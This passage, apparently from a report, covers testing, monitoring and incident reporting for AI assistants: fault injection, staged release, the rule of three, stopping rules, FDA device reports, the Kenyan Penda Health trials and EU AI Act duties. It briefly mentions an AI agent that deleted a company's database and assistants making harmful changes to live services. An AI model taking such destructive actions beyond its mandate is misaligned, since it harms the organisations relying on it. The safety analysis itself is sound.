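*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives a good reason to test the monitors as well. The team running an AI agent found that 67 of its automatic checks had been running empty commands for months. The team now plants violations to see whether the checks catch them.

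Other researchers inject faults to test the agent. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a system that breaks something in a cluster of servers and scores how an operations agent responds. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) studies faults in the connection between agents and their tools, such as delays, altered data and replies that never arrive. Its mix of faults is based on incidents found in 1,774 public software projects, so the test depends less on the testers' imagination. It concludes that larger models are not more tolerant of faults, so a team shouldn't expect upgrading to a larger model to solve the problem.

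These tests mostly leave people out. The on-call team could include them by feeding the assistant old data during an exercise and measuring how long the engineer takes to notice. Even then, fault injection finds only weaknesses that a known type of fault can trigger. It would not have revealed that the manager in the earlier example had put an engineer on call for services she had never restarted.

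### Staged release

In a staged release, an organisation gives the assistant to a few users or grants it a little authority, and expands its use only if the results are good. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes the start of one in England's National Health Service. The AI first ran silently, and the results helped the team choose the AI's settings and prepare safety documents for later use. For agents, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that the next stage be a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback.

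The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

A staged release is the only one of these tests with real work, real consequences and ordinary night shifts, so it can reveal workarounds and unexpected workload that a simulation would miss. But a small stage covers few cases and can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an assistant fails dangerously in one case out of 10,000, and a service handles 10,000 cases a day. If the assistant handles 1% of them, the team has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure on the first day.

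Problems can also take longer to appear than a rollout stage lasts. In OpenAI's outage of December 2024, cached addresses hid the fault until the new monitoring service had spread widely. Other weaknesses may appear only when everyone uses the assistant. During a pilot on one ward, nurses can ask colleagues on other wards who still do the work by hand, but after full release there may be no such colleagues left.

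### The rule of three

All these tests raise the question of how much a clean result proves. If an assistant and its users fail at a rate *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The upper limit is therefore about

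3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It was the rule of thumb used earlier for discarded alerts and shuttle flights.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

If each simulated case takes 20 minutes, 3,000 cases would take 1,000 hours. A single failure would raise the number of cases needed to about 4,700. Asking 300 people to do the same ten cases doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases, because all 300 people might fail an eleventh.

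A team can reduce the work by testing the assistant first and then its users. Suppose a long silent trial shows that the assistant is badly wrong in 1% of cases. The team then gives staff 30 different cases with bad advice, and staff catch every error. By the rule of three, they could still miss up to about 10% of such errors, so badly wrong advice could get past them in up to about 1 in 1,000 cases overall. The silent trial may need thousands of cases, but it takes no time from the staff who would use the assistant. The calculation holds only if the 30 errors resemble those the assistant makes at work and staff check as carefully in the test as they do at work. It also leaves out harm from staff rejecting good advice.

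After an update to the assistant, the team has to start at least part of the count again.

### Rare combinations and slow changes

An organisational accident usually needs several conditions at once, which makes it hard to reproduce in a test. Suppose a loss requires a faulty data feed, an inexperienced engineer on call and a second incident, and each occurs on one day in 20. If they are independent, all three coincide on one day in 8,000, or about once in 22 years. A six-month trial would almost certainly miss the combination. Yet among 100 similar organisations, it would occur four or five times a year.

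Engineers can deliberately create combinations of faults, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty possible faults form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The Kubernetes system described above injects only one fault per scenario. Hazard analysis can help a team choose which combinations to test, but some will remain untested.

Tests before deployment miss slow changes for a different reason. They measure people who learned the work without the assistant, so they can't show how those people will perform after two years of using it. They also can't include newcomers who have never worked without it.

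Performance may also improve with time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that most of the research overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. There is tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together in studies that gave this feedback, but few of the experiments varied it deliberately, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

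Organizations should repeat the joint test, perhaps every six months, with new cases of similar difficulty. Each repeat needs a group that works without the assistant, because joint results can hide a decline in people's own skills.

### Conditions for stopping

Because tests before deployment miss so much, a team should decide in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the assistant. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive medicine, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside preset limits. El Arab and colleagues want evaluations of nursing agents to specify stopping rules and say which role has the authority to interrupt or end the agent's work. They also recommend measuring failed escalation and unsafe agreement, in which a person accepts bad advice.

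For the on-call assistant, the conditions might look like this.

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A required data feed stops | The assistant gives no advice until it returns |
| The supplier changes the model | The new version runs silently until it has passed the tests |
| Engineers accept too many planted wrong diagnoses | They record their own diagnosis before seeing the assistant's |
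| Unaided results fall below the agreed level | Engineers do more of the work without the assistant |
| The assistant makes a harmful change to a live service | It loses permission to make changes that day |

Suppose the team accepts an error rate of 5% and checks 20 of the assistant's diagnoses each week. If it stops the assistant whenever it finds three errors in a week, chance alone will cause a stop about four times a year. If it waits for five, false stops will occur about once in seven years. But if the true error rate triples to 15%, the team will take about six weeks on average to detect the change with a limit of five, compared with less than two with a limit of three. A sensible compromise is to investigate at three errors and stop the assistant at five.

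Stopping the assistant can also be dangerous. If the company has doubled its workload or halved its team since the assistant arrived, the engineers may be unable to do everything by hand. The team therefore needs to test working without the assistant before it has to, starting with one service during a quiet shift. It should also decide which work it would postpone, because an organisation that cannot cope without the assistant will be under pressure to keep it running after a stopping condition has been met.

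## What incident records show about harm

Only records of real use can show how often a weakness found in testing harms anyone. The best records are for medical devices, because American law requires companies to report deaths, injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Computer operations has no comparable public database. The AWS outage of December 2025 became public through anonymous sources, and the PocketOS deletion became public because the company's founder chose to write about it.

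### Reports and recalls of medical devices

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm, 9% a disruption to care, and 4% a near miss, in which somebody caught the problem in time. Most of the others described hazards that could have caused harm in different circumstances.

An algorithm's error was the main problem in only 25 of the 266 reports. One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266, and many reports concern mechanical faults, such as an arm that moved without a command. Just over half of the harm consisted of extra X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a failed scan.

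Mistakes in how people used the devices were rare but more often harmful. Ten of the 18 reports about use described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 about the device itself. Part of this difference may exist because people don't bother to report their own harmless mistakes. In five of the 18 reports, a home heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the readings may have been correct. The manufacturer blamed use error. One user delayed going to hospital because of the reading. The belief that a normal reading rules out a heart attack was a latent condition that testing the algorithm would not have revealed.

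Recalls provide a second measure. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. A recall can mean a software fix or a new warning rather than removal from use.

The share of devices eventually recalled is probably higher. Among the recalled devices, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and many of the 903 had been authorised more recently than that. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the FDA's list had fewer than 700 devices in 2023, so over 200 of the 903 were recent additions. It also cites a research letter by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which counted 60 devices with 182 recall events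 by November 2024. Three extra months probably don't explain 17 more devices, so the two teams may have matched devices to recalls differently.

Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a published clinical study and 7.8% of those without one, but other differences between the devices matter more than whether a study was published. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with no information about a clinical study had a 39% higher hazard of recall, with an interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. They count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher, a lower standard than usual.

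For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. A hospital that relied on those records would have had no warning of about half the recalls. They matched records by manufacturer and device name, however, so they may have missed some.

### Why reports do not give a rate

To turn reports into a rate of harm, someone needs to know how often people used the device and what share of the harm they reported:

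rate = reports of harm ÷ (share reported × number of uses).

Forty reports of harm from a device can reflect very different rates of harm. If hospitals used the device ten million times and reported half of all harm, the rate is eight per million uses. If they used it one million times and reported 1% of the harm, the rate is 4,000 per million.

The 16% for harm is therefore a share of reports, not of uses. It would fall if manufacturers reported more minor faults, although patients would be no safer. The 4% for near misses looks too low. People normally catch more errors than they miss, yet reports of harm outnumber reports of near misses by about four to one, which suggests that most near misses go unreported.

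*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices on the FDA's AI list. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and the two largest sources were a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The analysis of 266 reports excluded blood glucose meters because it found no evidence that they used machine learning, so researchers disagree about which devices to count.

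It is also hard to tell what part the AI played in an event. The location was missing from all 943 reports, the date was missing from 32%, and 73% did not specify whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports were classified as deaths, but the caller in one said the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing in the other indicated that the device was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), reviewers judged that AI might have contributed to the events in 108 of 429 reports. Another 148 reports contained too little information to tell, so AI could have contributed in up to 60% of them.

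The reporting categories suit a broken part better than a latent condition. Babic and colleagues point out that a model may become less accurate as the patient population changes, or work badly for one group, without fitting the category "malfunction". If an AI finds nothing on a mammogram and the radiologist then misses the cancer, probably nobody will file a report, because nobody knows at the time that anything went wrong. Finding out whether such harm is common therefore requires studies that follow patients.

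### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff who see patients are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe. Penda's AI Consult tool sends their notes, without patients' names, to the language model GPT-4o and displays its advice.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the system. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), 37 of which raised major safety concerns. In 67 of the 115, at least some of the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

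The tool also reduced existing risks. In 547 consultations (37%), the reviewers had safety concerns about what the clinician wrote before seeing any advice. The advice removed the risk in 67 consultations, by coincidence the same number, and reduced it in another 51. (The abstract wrongly counts all 118 as fully mitigated.)

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), but this comparison is weaker than it looks. When they audited the major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Such advice counts as adopted if the clinician changes nothing, whereas beneficial advice counts only if the clinician changes the notes. They also found that many of these cases were matters of judgement, and that one reviewer had contributed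 ten of the 37.

The second study tested a newer version that gave advice automatically, with a green, yellow or red signal. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

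| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The apparent benefit depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted figures slightly favour the group without AI. The adjustment is sensible because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool.

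The findings of the record review and the trial can both be true. In the record review, harmful advice reached the notes in about 46 of every 1,000 consultations, and the tool removed or reduced a risk in about 80. Most errors in primary care don't lead to treatment failure, since many patients recover anyway. If one in 20 did, the tool would cause about 2.3 failures per 1,000 patients and prevent about 4, a net reduction of 1.7. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, which includes this result. A trial that compares averages can't distinguish a tool that does nothing from one that harms some patients and helps slightly more.

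Harmful advice had become uncommon in the newer version. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe in 42 and the clinician's response unjustified in 716. Most of the advice was good, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases, so ignoring good advice was probably the more common problem.

The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. By the same kind of calculation, a trial would need roughly 50,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.6%. They cite an estimate of more than 100,000 patients for modest differences in rarer events such as hospitalisation.

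The trial could also have missed rare harm. None of its 4,693 patients had a related serious event, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda's clinics handled 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024, so a rate that high would mean about 50 such events every three months if every clinician used the tool. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation, for whom wrong advice may be most dangerous.

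Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but too short to discover a missed cancer or the effects of untreated high blood pressure. The whole trial lasted 12 weeks, so it couldn't show whether clinicians lose skill or managers cut supervision after years with the tool. The abstract describes the assistance as "safe", but the discussion includes a more careful warning that finding no difference is not evidence of equivalent safety.

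### What an investigator needs to record

When someone is hurt, a record of the AI's output alone will rarely reveal a latent condition. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, offers a wider framework in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He developed it from the official investigations of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator, who was supposed to supervise the car, was looking away from the road.

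Macrae identifies five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and assume) and cultural. The table lists some of the investigators' findings under these headings and shows how each heading applies to an AI assistant in operations.

| Source of risk | In the Tempe crash | What to record about an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software drove | Permissions, connected systems, and defences that depend on one another |
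| Organisational | Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one | Staffing, workload and training at the time |
| Technological | The software kept reclassifying Herzberg and failed to predict her path | Model version, standing instructions, inputs and full output |
| Epistemic | The software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk | What the user saw and believed, and which situations tests had covered |
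| Cultural | Uber could review operators' behaviour on video but rarely did | Earlier overrides and near misses, and what anyone did about them |

Macrae built the framework from a single accident, so it is more useful as a checklist than as proof that every failure has all five sources. Using it makes investigators consider causes other than the operator looking away.

Some of this information disappears quickly. The supplier may replace the model within weeks, so the investigator needs its exact version and should ask the supplier to keep it available. Running the same input once may not reproduce the error, because a language model can answer differently each time. A copy of the screen is better evidence than the log for establishing what the user saw, because a warning in the log could have been at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolled through.

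Permissions can be wrong without anyone noticing, so the investigator should compare the actual settings with the intended ones. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the AI. The error affected 45 consultations before the team corrected it.

Comparing current overrides with earlier ones can reveal that people have stopped checking an assistant's suggestions. Suppose nurses rejected 12% of suggestions in January and 3% in June, while a sample shows that 10% of all suggestions were wrong each month. In June, the nurses must have accepted at least seven wrong suggestions in every 100. A manager who saw only the drop in overrides might think that the assistant had improved.

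An investigator also needs records from days without incidents. If a ward was short-staffed on eight of the ten nights with an incident and on 80% of all nights, the comparison provides no evidence that low staffing contributed.

Besides the version, Sebin and Karaman Sebin want reports to include the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, the harm and, where it can be defined, the number of uses. Their list omits permissions, which are essential in reports about agents. Most organisations can easily count uses, because software can log each one automatically. A hospital could therefore calculate its own rate of reported near misses, even though nobody can calculate such a rate from the national database.

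### Who has to report and monitor

In the United States, medical device manufacturers have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection, according to Babic and colleagues. Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. So if a nurse catches an AI's wrong dose in time, her hospital does not have to report the weakness she found.

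These rules cover only software that counts as a medical device. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, although the tool advised on diagnosis and treatment. In the record review, Agweyu and colleagues write that it is unclear why developers and users would take on the burden of continuous monitoring without a legal requirement.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations that use "high-risk" systems as well as on those that make them. As adopted in 2024, it requires users to:

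- follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system;
- monitor how it works, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety;
- tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Organisations should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

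| Assistant | Likely position under the Act's 2024 categories |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls or emergency patients by urgency | High-risk, from December 2027 |
| Serves as a safety component in running a power grid, water supply or road traffic | High-risk, from December 2027 |
| Diagnoses disease, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk, from August 2028 |
| Summarises notes for a nurse's handover | Outside, unless it counts as such a medical device or falls under a listed use |
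| Works in an aircraft or railway safety system | Mostly left to aviation and rail law |
| Writes code or repairs servers for an ordinary business | Normally outside |

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would therefore probably not have been high-risk. A cloud company's assistant could be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, but most coding and on-call tools don't. The 2024 text also generally exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. Public authorities get a later deadline instead of this exemption.

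The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many energy, health, transport and cloud organisations to report significant incidents, including some outages, whatever the cause. They have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such an incident, but the directive doesn't require them to record what an AI assistant contributed.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for latent conditions. Half of the recalls that Ren and colleagues studied came more than 458 days after authorisation, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the early ones before it learned of the fault. Keeping a small sample of ordinary cases for several years, with the model version and the user's response, would preserve a baseline at little cost, if privacy rules allow it.
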